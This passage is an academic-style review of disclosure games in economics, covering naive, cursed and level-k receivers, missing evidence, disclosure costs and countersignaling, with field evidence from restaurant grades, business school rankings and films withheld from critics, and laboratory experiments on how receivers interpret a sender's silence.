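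They do suggest that full cursedness might arise when people see many past choices but never find out what the choosers knew. A diner, for example, can see how many restaurants have no sticker but seldom learns their ratings.

In a variant by Cohen and Li (2022), people neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe. It isn't clear which kind of event silence is. The receiver observes it, which should presumably help her interpret it correctly, but to do so she has to imagine what a sender with a 5 would have done. Jin and colleagues suggest that this kind of hypothetical thinking is why the receiver's task is harder than the sender's.

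In level-k reasoning, people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player acts at random, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below. A level-1 receiver thinks silence is random and guesses 3. Jin et al. note that her beliefs about the state after silence match those of a fully cursed receiver. A sender who expects that guess hides a 1 or a 2, and a receiver who expects this guesses 1.5. At the next levels up, the sender hides only a 1 and the receiver guesses 1.

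A level-k receiver's error depends on how many steps of reasoning the game requires. In the five-state game, a few steps are enough to reach the right answer. In the continuous game, her guesses after silence are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never reach 0. A fully cursed receiver guesses the average state in both games because she infers nothing from silence.

The cursed and level-k models also make different predictions about senders. The receiver in a disclosure game has no private information for a cursed sender to misjudge, so that sender acts like a rational one. A level-k sender may fail to see that a skeptical receiver makes hiding pointless. An experimenter can test between the models by having a computer play the receiver, as Benndorf and colleagues did. Unraveling still failed, which cursedness could not have caused. Deversi and colleagues attribute the failure to the senders' bounded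 rationality.

*Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) models how receivers categorize situations rather than how they reason about strategies. A coarse thinker groups similar situations together and interprets a message the same way in all of them. Suppose a diner eats half of her meals in a country without hygiene ratings, where the absence of a rating is uninformative, and the other half in a country where restaurants with a 1 or a 2 hide their ratings. If she puts both countries in the same category, she averages the correct estimates for each, 3 and 1.5, and guesses 2.25 in both. A half-cursed receiver would make the same guess in the second country.

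But a coarse thinker can misread evidence that a cursed receiver would get right. If she lumps hygiene stickers together with the meaningless awards that some cafés hang on the wall, she will underrate even a café that displays a 5. She may also respond to evidence that is true but irrelevant. Mullainathan and his co-authors give the example of a shampoo whose maker truthfully advertised that it contained silk, though the company's spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. They argue that people like silky hair and so think better of a shampoo that contains silk.

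Coarse thinkers can guess too high or too low when a sender is silent. A diner who associates a restaurant with nothing posted on its door with a job applicant who refuses to give references might guess too low. A cursed receiver's guess always lies between the right answer and the prior average, so she never guesses too low when the silent senders are worse than average. Most of Mullainathan and colleagues' formal model concerns messages with no useful content, but in a 2006 version they also argued that persuaders can leave out informative messages without the audience assuming the worst.

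### Confusion, inattention and unawareness

A receiver who guesses 3 after silence may be naive, but she may also have misunderstood the game, failed to look at the message, or never heard of the missing evidence. These problems affect senders differently and call for different remedies.

A confused receiver who guesses at random will guess 3 on average after silence, just as a naive receiver does. But she also guesses 3 on average after proof of a 5, which a naive receiver never does. To separate the two, Jin and co-authors first estimated how often receivers guessed at random when the sender had reported the number. After they excluded the few receivers who got most reported numbers wrong, the estimates ranged from about 5% to 11%, depending on the version of the experiment. When they used only this confusion and some receivers' concern for fairness to predict guesses after silence, their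 predictions were off by 1.2 to 1.4 points on average. When they also allowed receivers to be naive, the error fell below 0.25.

Receivers who guess at random out of confusion don't stop unraveling. If a fifth of receivers do this, they contribute the same amount to the average guess whether the sender reports or stays silent. The sender's choice then depends only on the other four-fifths, and if those are sophisticated, every sender above 1 still reports.

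The same is true of inattentive customers who never look at the door, as long as showing a sticker is free. Otherwise, inattention makes disclosure less worthwhile. Suppose reporting lowers the sender's payoff by 0.6 points and all attentive receivers are sophisticated. If every receiver is attentive, a sender with a 2 reports, because reporting raises the guess from 1 to 2. If half of them never look, reporting raises the average guess by only 0.5, so the sender stays silent. Larger stickers might help inattentive customers, but they wouldn't help naive ones, who already read the stickers.

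Some customers know that they overlook things. A diner who knows she misses half of all rating stickers has good reason not to assume the worst when she doesn't see one. She would have similar reason if some restaurants had no rating to show.

An unaware receiver doesn't know that a kind of evidence exists, so she cannot notice its absence. A tourist who has never heard of English hygiene ratings won't wonder why a restaurant has no sticker. In *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), an unaware buyer keeps her original beliefs when the seller discloses nothing, because she cannot think about what sellers with other ratings would have done. Every seller with a below-average rating therefore prefers to say nothing. In the five-state game, the 1s and 2s would disclose nothing, as they would with naive receivers.

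The difference between the tourist and a naive customer appears once a restaurant discloses its rating. When the tourist sees a 5 on one door, she learns that restaurants have ratings, and if she is otherwise sophisticated, she will be suspicious of the next restaurant that doesn't post one. A naive customer can see a hundred posted ratings and still think that a restaurant that doesn't post one is average. Grossman's house buyer, who doesn't know what to ask, is closer to the tourist, and a disclosure law would help him even if he reasons perfectly about everything he has thought of.

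According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper analyzed this failure of unraveling in 2021. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies when informed people would choose to make others aware. In its model, a principal doesn't know an agent's costs and hasn't thought of every level they might take. If she has overlooked only low-cost agents, no agent tells her about them. If she has overlooked an especially high-cost kind of agent, the others may gain by mentioning it, because they look better in comparison.

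*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested the idea in an experiment. A seller knew the quality of a good and could disclose verifiable information about it before a buyer decided how many units to buy. The information had two dimensions. In the control treatment, buyers knew about both dimensions but were uncertain about their values. In the unawareness treatment, they were uncertain about the first dimension and unaware that there was a second.

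In theory, information should unravel in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment, and the results fit this prediction. However, Li and Schipper found a different cause from the one in the theory. Some sellers naively brought up the second dimension, which confused buyers who had not known about it. The experiment therefore supports the predicted outcome but is weak evidence that sellers exploit unawareness by keeping quiet.

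## Other reasons for silence, and what market data can show

Senders may also withhold evidence from receivers who reason perfectly. In the five-state game, missing evidence or disclosure costs were enough to stop unraveling. A sender with good news may also stay silent to avoid looking too eager to share it. A researcher who finds silent firms can't conclude that their customers are naive until she has accounted for these other reasons.

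### Senders who may have nothing to show

A café with an inspection rating of 1 can leave the rating off its door and pass for a new café that hasn't been inspected yet. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) cites a 1985 model of this kind by Ronald Dye, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988.

Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and half of all senders have evidence. Those whose state is below some cutoff t withhold it. Silent senders are then a mixture. Half of all senders have no evidence, and their average state is 1/2. A further share of t/2 have evidence but hide it, and their average state is t/2. After silence, the receiver's best guess is the weighted average:

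(1/2 · 1/2 + t/2 · t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

The sender at the cutoff is indifferent when this guess equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The lowest 41% of senders with evidence hide it, although every receiver understands what they are doing.

In the model with naive receivers, the cutoff was c/(1 + c), where c is the share of receivers who are naive. About 71% of receivers would have to be naive to produce a cutoff of 0.41. More generally, if a share q of senders has no evidence, the cutoff is √q/(1 + √q), the same as if a share √q of receivers were naive. For example, if one sender in a hundred has no evidence, senders hide as much as they would if one receiver in ten were naive.

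Such a small doubt has this much effect because full disclosure would remove the receiver's reason to be suspicious of silence. If every sender with evidence disclosed it, only senders without evidence would be silent, and the receiver would guess 1/2 after silence, however few such senders there were. Senders with evidence of a state below 1/2 would then start to stay silent too.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium in their model when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is informed. What senders withhold depends on their motives. A manager who wants the highest possible share price hides extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are close to those of investors discloses extremely bad news and hides moderately bad news.

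A sender who discloses a great deal can still leave this kind of doubt. Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. These investors don't know when trading started, so they can't rule out bad early months that the published record omits.

### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) studied costly disclosure. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the harm done when competitors read the information. In the continuous game, suppose every sender has evidence and disclosure costs k. If senders below t stay silent, the receiver guesses t/2 after silence. The sender at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing, which yields t − k, and staying silent, which yields t/2, so the cutoff is t = 2k. At a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of senders stay silent, and at about 0.21, the lowest 41% do.

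*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines missing evidence and disclosure costs in one model. Each sender has a state x and a cost c, which the receiver doesn't observe directly. If P is the receiver's guess of x after silence, a sender discloses when x − c is at least P. The guess must be right on average, so P is the average state among senders who stay silent, those with x less than P + c. If everyone has the same cost, this is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each sender's cost is either zero or infinite, it is Dye's model, because a sender with an infinite cost never discloses, just like a sender without evidence.

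Between these extremes, there is no single cutoff. A firm with mediocre news and a low disclosure cost may disclose, while a firm with better news and a high cost stays silent. Bertomeu and his co-authors fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found strong support for random costs. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which they argue classical models without random costs would rule out.

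They also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender has to prove. If disclosure costs a tenth of what a product is worth, even the seller of a nearly worthless product does better by disclosing than by staying silent and having buyers guess that it is worth 0. But with a fixed cost of 0.1, sellers of products worth less than 0.1 always stay silent.

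In theory, a firm that can't afford to prove its product's value could still reveal it by publicly wasting an amount of money equal to that value. Buyers could then infer the value from the amount wasted. Because this would leave the firm with nothing, Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally settle on this arrangement.

### Good senders who don't want to look eager

The silent senders discussed so far had bad news or none, but *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) explains why senders with good news may also keep quiet. Suppose a sender's quality is between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and anyone at 0.4 or above holds a certificate. The receiver also has private information about the sender, which is favorable with probability equal to the sender's quality.

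If nobody shows the certificate, a receiver who has heard something favorable guesses a quality of 2/3, and one who has heard something unfavorable guesses 1/3. A sender with a quality of 0.4, the minimum for the certificate, can then expect a guess of about 0.47, and a sender with a quality of 1 can expect 0.67. If the receiver assumes that anyone who shows a certificate only just earned it, and so guesses 0.4, every holder does better by hiding it. That assumption is reasonable because the weakest holders can expect the least from their reputation and so have the most to gain from showing the certificate.

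In another version of the example, private information separates the best senders from the rest more sharply. In one equilibrium of that version, senders between 0.4 and about 0.87 show the certificate, while better senders rely on their reputation instead. Economists call this countersignaling. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in both versions.

Harbaugh and To find that tougher or finer standards can remove the silent equilibria. In the first version, full disclosure becomes the only outcome if the certificate requires more than 0.5, or if a second certificate is set at 0.6. Coarse grades can make the best businesses less willing to show theirs. This complicates the advice a regulator might draw from the model of naive receivers, where a few coarse grades made it harder for businesses just above the bottom to hide.

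For evidence, Harbaugh and To looked at whether economics professors with doctorates used titles such as "Dr." in 26 departments in one US state. In voicemail greetings, 6 of 128 professors did so at universities with doctoral programs, compared with 33 of 121 at universities without them. On course syllabi, 1 of 124 and 29 of 70 did. All of these professors had a title and could mention it without effort or expense, so neither the burden of disclosure nor missing evidence explains the difference. Local custom might explain it, although a custom of modesty is itself one of the equilibria in the model.

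In *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016), Bederson, Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern among restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. Starting in October 2011, inspectors there asked each manager before the inspection whether to post the resulting grade online. Managers agreed in 58% of about 65,000 routine inspections. The rate was 66% when the restaurant earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. Yet at their latest inspection, 60% of restaurants with no violations disclosed their grade, compared with 67% of those that got an A despite a few minor violations.

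Disclosure costs can account for the decline in disclosure from A to D. The grade was free, but the manager might be out when the inspector came, and grades were not disclosed by default. Costs can't easily explain why the cleanest restaurants disclosed less than slightly worse ones. Bederson and his co-authors also tested whether managers feared an unpredictable result, but restaurants with more variable records were no less likely to disclose. Restaurants already displaying an A did not avoid the risk of a new grade either, since they were more likely than others to disclose again.

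The best support for countersignaling comes from the review site Yelp. Among A restaurants listed there, 46% of those that didn't disclose their grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with about 23% of those that did. Popularity didn't discourage disclosure among B restaurants, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that well-known restaurants don't need a grade.

Countersignaling still explains only a small part of the silence. The cleanest restaurants were 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to disclose than the next group, but a third of that next group was silent as well. The Maricopa data cover only restaurants' choices, so they can't show how diners interpreted a missing grade. The setting also differs from the standard game in two ways. Managers chose whether to disclose before they knew the grade, although past results helped them predict it. The county also posted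 every violation online, so a determined diner could work out a silent restaurant's grade.

Business schools know their rankings before they decide whether to mention them. For *Strategic Disclosure* (2014), Luca and Smith checked the main web pages of 240 US business schools in spring 2012. About 9% of schools in the top ten of the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking mentioned any ranking, compared with 40% of those ranked 11 to 25 and 88% of those ranked 26 to 50. The share fell to about two-thirds among schools ranked below 75 or not at all.

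Adding a line to a website costs almost nothing and the rankings are public, so neither cost nor missing evidence explains why the top schools were silent. Luca and Smith favor countersignaling, but it is hard to separate from the simpler possibility that everybody already knows Stanford is good. They found that business schools with more mentions in the *New York Times* were less likely to display a ranking, which fits both explanations. Lower-ranked schools had many rankings to choose from, including regional and specialist ones. Of the schools that mentioned a ranking, 72% left out informative details, for example by writing "top 20" when the school was 20th.

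Luca and Smith didn't observe how applicants interpreted a missing ranking, but a later study by Moos examined this. According to Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026), prospective students can read a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, and staying out can spare a lower-status program unwelcome scrutiny. Reading absence as neutral could be naive, or it could be sensible if many decent schools don't take part.

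### Telling the other causes apart

Countersignaling is easier to detect than the other causes because the best senders are among those who stay silent. Missing evidence, disclosure costs and naive receivers all lead senders with low states to stay silent, and they can produce the same cutoff. The table compares the three cases from the continuous game in which the lowest 41% of senders with evidence hide it.

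| Cause of silence | Average state of silent senders | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Half of senders have no evidence | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disclosure costs 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 71% of receivers are naive | 0.21 | 0.41 |

A researcher who knows only which of these senders disclosed can't tell the cases apart. She also needs to know what receivers believed about the silent senders and how good those senders really were. Receivers overrate silent senders on average only in the case with naive receivers.

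Buyers' reactions to newly disclosed facts can show what they believed before. Until a US law of 1990 led to mandatory nutrition labels on most foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to label their products. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. All low-fat dressings already had a label, while most of the fattier ones didn't. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and those with the most fat lost significant sales once they had to disclose it.

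If buyers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled dressing, they would have learned nothing from the labels on the fattest ones. So these buyers were not maximally skeptical, but they weren't necessarily naive either. A sophisticated buyer who knew that unlabeled dressings ranged from fairly fatty to very fatty would have expected something in between, and she too would have bought less of the fattest ones after seeing their labels. To show that buyers were naive, a study would need evidence that they underestimated the average fat content of unlabeled dressings.

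Countersignaling is unlikely to explain why some dressings had no label, because the leanest ones all had labels. A lack of evidence is also an unlikely explanation, since a manufacturer can measure the fat in its own product. Small disclosure costs could still explain the silence, although Mathios describes disclosure in this market as cheap and credible.

Restaurant customers also react to new information. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose, demand began to respond to changes in hygiene, and fewer people were hospitalized with foodborne illnesses. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants didn't fully explain the drop in hospitalizations. In San Francisco, Dai and Luca (2018) found in *Digitizing Disclosure* that posting hygiene scores on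 Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others.

These results rule out the idea that diners already knew how clean each kitchen was, but they provide little evidence about how diners interpret silence. Before 1998, Los Angeles restaurants had no grade cards to withhold, so diners had no reason to be suspicious when a window lacked one.

### Films that studios hide from critics

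Film studios usually show a new film to critics before its release. When they don't, the industry calls it a cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo used cold openings to compare what audiences expected with what they got, so of these field studies, theirs is the most informative about naive receivers.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of these from critics. *To Review or Not to Review* (2012) found that opening cold, without reviews, was associated with 10% to 30% more domestic revenue, after controlling for quality, budget, advertising and other factors. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013) matched withheld films with reviewed films that had been similarly likely to open cold, and found a difference of 35% to 55%. If moviegoers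 had correctly inferred quality from the lack of reviews, withheld films should have earned about as much on average as reviewed films of the same quality.

Three other findings suggest that the withheld films earned more because audiences overestimated them, not because they had something the controls missed, such as a brilliant trailer. Audiences rated the withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as disappointed viewers would. The revenue gain was also smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films often arrived after the American reviews. Finally, a studio with a brilliant trailer should have spent heavily to show it, yet withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets had a smaller revenue advantage.

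The other causes of silence fit films poorly. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review* puts the cost of screening a film for critics in the thousands of dollars, while the median film in its sample cost $35 million to make. Studios almost always show their films to test audiences, so they know roughly how good the films are. They weren't countersignaling either, because critics loved none of the films that studios withheld from them before release. Those films averaged 30 out of 100 with critics, and none reached 67.

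The evidence has two weaknesses. Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and they may choose those that, for unmeasured reasons, stand to gain from it. The revenue gain was also statistically insignificant in 2000–2005, when studios withheld about 6% of films, but large in 2006–2009, when they withheld about 18%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned over time how little audiences minded a lack of reviews. This would explain why cold openings became more common, but not why the early ones earned so little extra.

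It is also unclear what kind of mistake the moviegoers made. The gain has to come from people who would have stayed home after a bad review but went when there was none, because people who never read reviews would treat reviewed and withheld films alike. Some of those who went may have noticed the missing reviews but inferred nothing from them, as a naive receiver would. Others may not have noticed, and Brown and his co-authors concede that many moviegoers probably don't know when a film has opened cold. An experimenter can remove this ambiguity by making sure the receiver sees the silence and knows that the sender could have shown evidence for free.

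### When assuming the worst is a mistake

When some sellers have no evidence to disclose, a customer who has learned about unraveling can make bad decisions by treating every silence as proof of the lowest quality.

In the continuous game where half of all senders have no evidence, if every receiver guesses 0 after silence, all senders with evidence disclose it. The silent senders are then only those without evidence, whose average state is 1/2, so the guess of 0 is too low on average. The average squared error across all senders is about 0.167. It is about 0.057 with sophisticated receivers, who guess 0.41 after silence. If all receivers are naive and guess 1/2, every informed sender below 1/2 stays silent, but the average squared error is still only about 0.063.

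Naive receivers therefore come close to the sophisticated result, while maximally skeptical receivers do almost three times as badly. Which mistake is worse depends on how many senders lack evidence. If fewer than one in seven do, maximal skepticism is better than naivety, because the benefit of the evidence it draws out outweighs the harm from the errors it causes. Sophisticated receivers do better than maximally skeptical ones whenever some senders lack evidence.

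The skeptical rule also unfairly harms senders who have no evidence to show. Customers assume that a new café with a spotless kitchen is as dirty as the worst café in town, and the new café can do nothing about it. A better remedy is to let senders prove that they have no evidence. If the inspector gave every new café a dated notice saying it was awaiting its first inspection, new cafés would display the notice, and customers would again have good reason to be suspicious of a café that displayed nothing.

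## Laboratory tests of how receivers read silence

A laboratory experiment can rule out the causes of silence that complicate field studies. If the sender always has evidence and can report it for free, and the receiver sees when the sender stays silent, then missing evidence, disclosure costs and inattention can't explain why bad news stays hidden. Countersignaling can't explain it either if the receiver has no other information about the sender.

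Jin and colleagues ran such an experiment at Harvard Business School with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. Each person played the five-state game for 45 rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and clicked either "report" or "skip". If the sender reported, the receiver saw the number. If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank message area and knew from the instructions that the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver then guessed the number in steps of one half.

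A receiver who guessed correctly earned 110 points. She earned 20 points less if she missed by 1, and about 53 less if she missed by 2. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, whatever the number was. Theory still predicts full disclosure with these payoffs.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback between rounds. In the second, the computer reassigned roles every round, again without feedback. In the third, roles also changed, and after each round both players learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed, and their own payoff.

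| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 2 who reported | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Across all three versions, senders who had a 1 reported it 11% of the time. The rate rose to 44.5% for a 2, 81% for a 3, and about 94% for a 4 or a 5. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed too high in every version, though feedback cut the error by more than half.

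### Why senders with a 2 are the ones to watch

A sender with a 1 can't lose by staying silent, since no guess is lower than 1. A sender with a 3 should report as long as the average guess after silence is below 3, which it was in every version. The right choice depended on how skeptical receivers were only for a sender with a 2. Reporting a 2 leads to a guess of about 2, so silence is better only if the average guess after silence is higher than that. The average was above 2 without feedback and below 2 with it.

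Jin and co-authors conclude that senders who hid a 2 from receivers without feedback were responding correctly to how those receivers behaved. But hiding a 2 raised the average guess by only about 0.04, because some receivers guessed a little too high even when they saw a 2, giving an average of 2.20 to 2.24. With so small a difference, it is unsurprising that senders were split between reporting and hiding. When receivers got feedback, reporting a 2 was clearly better, earning an average guess of 2.16, compared with 1.90 for silence.

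The results fit the earlier model of naive receivers fairly well. If naive receivers guess 3 after silence and sophisticated ones guess the true average of the hidden numbers, the average guesses correspond to about 40% naive receivers without feedback and about 16% with it. In the model, senders with a 2 may hide or report it when the naive share is between a third and a half, and they all report it when the share is lower. In the experiment without feedback, some senders with a 2 reported it and others hid it. With feedback, they reported it two-thirds of the time by the last five rounds, which is closer to the model's prediction that all of them would, but still short of it.

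Because senders hid so many 2s, the theoretically correct guess of 1 was not the most profitable one. At the disclosure rates in the version with fixed roles, a receiver who always guessed 1.5 after silence would have earned about 95 points per silent round, compared with 94 for always guessing 2 and 92 for always guessing 1. A receiver who applied the unraveling theorem literally would thus have done slightly worse than one who was a little too trusting. A fully naive receiver, who always guessed 3, would have earned only 75 points.

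### What each side believed about the other

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked players to estimate the average guess after silence and how often senders had reported each number. Without feedback, people who had played as senders estimated the average guess at 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, close to the true averages of 2.24 and 2.28. With feedback, they estimated 1.62, which was too low for the whole session but close to what receivers guessed by the end. More than 85% of senders' decisions were consistent with their own estimates, in that they reported numbers above the guess they expected and hid numbers below it.

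Receivers were less accurate about senders, believing that they had reported a 2 in 27% to 32% of cases, when the true rates were 42% to 50%. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. A receiver with these beliefs will overestimate how often silent senders have a 2 or a 3, and will guess too high even if she reasons correctly from her beliefs.

In the versions where participants switched roles, the same people made both sets of estimates. They had hidden low numbers themselves and knew roughly how receivers would respond, but they still misjudged what other people's silence meant. A sender only has to predict the typical guess, while a receiver has to think hypothetically, which Jin and colleagues consider harder.

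Players in this experiment were not paid for accurate estimates, so they may not have taken the questions seriously. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, repeated the version with fixed roles and no feedback at the University of Nottingham, but asked about beliefs every five rounds and paid for accuracy. In their baseline, the average hidden number was 1.96. Receivers' stated beliefs implied an average of 2.19, and their guesses averaged 2.26, so most of the error was already present in their beliefs about senders.

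These beliefs also show that the average receiver was only partly naive. She knew that senders with high numbers reported more often than senders with low ones, but she underestimated the difference.

### How naive were the receivers?

Jin and colleagues also estimated naivety from the receivers' guesses. They treated a receiver's beliefs after silence as a mixture of the correct beliefs and fully naive ones, in which all five numbers are equally likely. The weight on the naive beliefs was somewhere between 4% and 59% with fixed roles and no feedback, between 3% and 56% with changing roles and no feedback, and between 0.1% and 14% with feedback.

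The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in half steps. Given how senders behaved without feedback, 2 was the best guess both for a receiver whose beliefs were almost correct and for one whose beliefs were more than half naive. A guess of 2 is therefore little evidence of how naive a receiver was.

These percentages describe the beliefs of a typical receiver, not the share of people who are naive. When Jin and co-authors estimated the weight for each person separately, most people were close to one extreme or the other. This suggests that some receivers understood silence well and others learned almost nothing from it. The experiment is good evidence that naive receivers exist, but it doesn't establish how many there are. The 40% figure above depends on the assumption that everyone else guessed the true average.

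### Were the receivers merely confused?

Confused receivers who guess at random overrate silent senders, as naive ones do, but they also guess too low after a reported 5. Suppose everyone who understood the game guessed 1.5 after silence and everyone else guessed at random, averaging 3. Half of the receivers would have to guess at random to produce the average of about 2.25 that Jin and colleagues found without feedback. That much random guessing would also have lowered the average guess after a reported 5 from 5 to about 4. The actual averages were 4.71 with fixed roles and 4.83 with changing roles.

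The objection is stronger if everyone who understood the game guessed 2, as they may have done because 2 was almost as profitable as 1.5. Random guessing by a quarter of receivers would then be enough to explain the average guess after silence. It would also put the average guess after a reported 5 at about 4.5, slightly below the actual figures.

Receivers in Montero and Sheth's experiment made almost no mistakes when they saw the number. In the baseline version, their average guesses for reported numbers from 1 to 5 were 1.04, 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 and 4.98, so they plainly understood the reports and wanted to guess correctly. Yet their guesses after silence were 0.3 too high on average. Random guessing at the low rate implied by their guesses after reports could account for only about 0.01 of that error.

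Hagenbach and Saucet's *Motivated Skepticism* (2024) found equally few signs of confusion in Berlin. Senders could name a range of numbers that included the true one, and receivers guessed within that range 98% of the time. This figure excludes 16 receivers who contradicted the evidence in more than half of their games, so a small minority was confused, as in the Harvard sessions.

Jin and colleagues' statistical test of confusion is less convincing than these simple averages. Their predictions for guesses after silence were off by more than 1.2 points when they allowed only for confusion and fairness, and adding naivety removed most of the error. But the predictions without naivety show the same errors for hidden numbers as for reported ones, as if receivers could see what the sender was hiding, so no receiver could have matched them. If the comparison had assumed that receivers knew only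 how often senders hid each number, the error to be explained would have been about half as large.

Two other explanations, kindness and caution, account poorly for receivers' high guesses. Receivers might guess high out of kindness, since a high guess earns the sender more. But when Jin and co-authors had 26 people at New York University repeat a guess with no sender's earnings at stake, the average guess rose slightly instead of falling. Receivers might also guess high out of caution, because a guess near the middle avoids very large errors. But Jin and co-authors calculate that even a strongly risk-averse receiver should raise her guess after silence only from 1.62 to 1.67.

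### Higher stakes and a longer scale

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the version with fixed roles, the choice between always guessing 1.5 after silence and always guessing 3 changed a receiver's earnings by about 8 cents per silent round. Receivers might have thought harder if the stakes had been higher.

At the end of these sessions, Jin and colleagues offered ten times the usual payment for one more decision. Each of the 57 receivers faced a computer that repeated a past sender's silence. Their payoffs fell 9.3% short of the best achievable, compared with 10.5% in the earlier rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher stakes did help senders, whose task was easier, cutting their shortfall from 5.5% to 3.4%. However, each receiver made only one such guess, and a naive guess still cost only about 80 cents, less than people lose by buying a bad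 car.

Another 84 people played a game with ten numbers instead of five, with changing roles and no feedback. When senders stayed silent, the number averaged 2.62 and receivers' guesses averaged 3.42, an overestimate of 0.8. Senders' choices were again roughly what the receivers' guesses would justify. They reported a 2 in 22% of cases, a 3 in 41%, a 4 in 71%, and numbers from 8 up in at least 96%.

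In the earlier model, full disclosure is harder to sustain on a finer scale. With five states, senders with a 2 are sure to report only if fewer than one receiver in three is naive, and with ten states that threshold drops to one in eight. The ten-number results are consistent with this. Senders with a 2 reported about half as often as in the comparable five-number sessions, and the rate for senders with a 3 fell from 78% to 41%.

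### Feedback, prices and repetition

With feedback, receivers overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.3 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.03 in the last 15. Without feedback and with fixed roles, they overestimated by 0.5 in the first 15 rounds and by 0.6 in the last 15. Practice helped receivers read silence only when they found out the hidden number. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender was silent, and senders gradually responded by hiding less.

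General information about senders was much less useful than feedback on particular guesses. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players in the versions with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number. In the next five rounds, the average guess after silence rose from 2.13 to 2.17 among players without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those with it. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were in the wrong direction. A regulator who publishes how many restaurants with each rating display their stickers gives diners the same kind of count, and the experiment suggests that few would draw the right conclusion.

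Feedback also helps explain why some earlier experiments came closer to full disclosure. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) set up laboratory markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and could either reveal it or let buyers bid blind, a practice from the film industry. Over time, behavior came to fit a model in which buyers "assume the worst" about unrevealed items well. By the end, the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most.

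Accounts differ on how complete the disclosure was. Benndorf and colleagues report that sellers in the same experiment learned to reveal more over 16 to 22 rounds but never revealed everything. Both accounts can be accurate if buyers became skeptical while some sellers kept hiding information.

An auction should not by itself protect naive buyers. The highest bidder wins, so the price of an item whose value the seller hasn't revealed depends on the most optimistic bidder. If 40% of buyers are naive and four of them bid, the chance that at least one is naive is 87%. Before any learning takes place, sellers should therefore earn more by staying silent in an auction than with a single buyer.

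In a market, losses can correct the buyers who most need it. The naive buyer wins the unrevealed items and then finds out that she overpaid, while her more skeptical rivals lose nothing. If sellers can see what unrevealed items sell for, they also learn when withholding information is no longer profitable. Repetition matters because each of these lessons takes a few rounds, and full disclosure is reached in several steps. In Jin and colleagues' sessions without feedback, players had more than twice as many rounds as in the 1989 markets, but they couldn't learn from their losses because they didn't see them.

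Jin and his co-authors also object that bidding introduces biases into the auction experiments. A buyer in a sealed-bid auction has reason to bid less than she thinks an item is worth, and she may bid even less when she is unsure. A low price for an unrevealed item may therefore reflect cautious bidding rather than skepticism about the seller's silence. Their own game avoids this problem because the receiver only guesses.

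Other early market experiments varied how likely the seller was to have information. Hagenbach and Saucet report that King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) both found that unraveling failed more often when the seller was less likely to be informed. The theory of missing evidence predicts this, and the result suggests that people in experiments respond to some legitimate reasons for silence, such as having no information, even if they misjudge silence meant to hide bad news.

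People may not carry what they learn over to new situations. Li and Schipper (2020) changed the number of states during an experimental session, and Jin and colleagues report that players had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of states to another. Real customers usually get worse feedback than laboratory players did. Diners rarely learn how clean a restaurant's kitchen was, though someone who buys an unlabeled cereal soon finds out whether it is crunchy.

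### Senders who stop reasoning too soon

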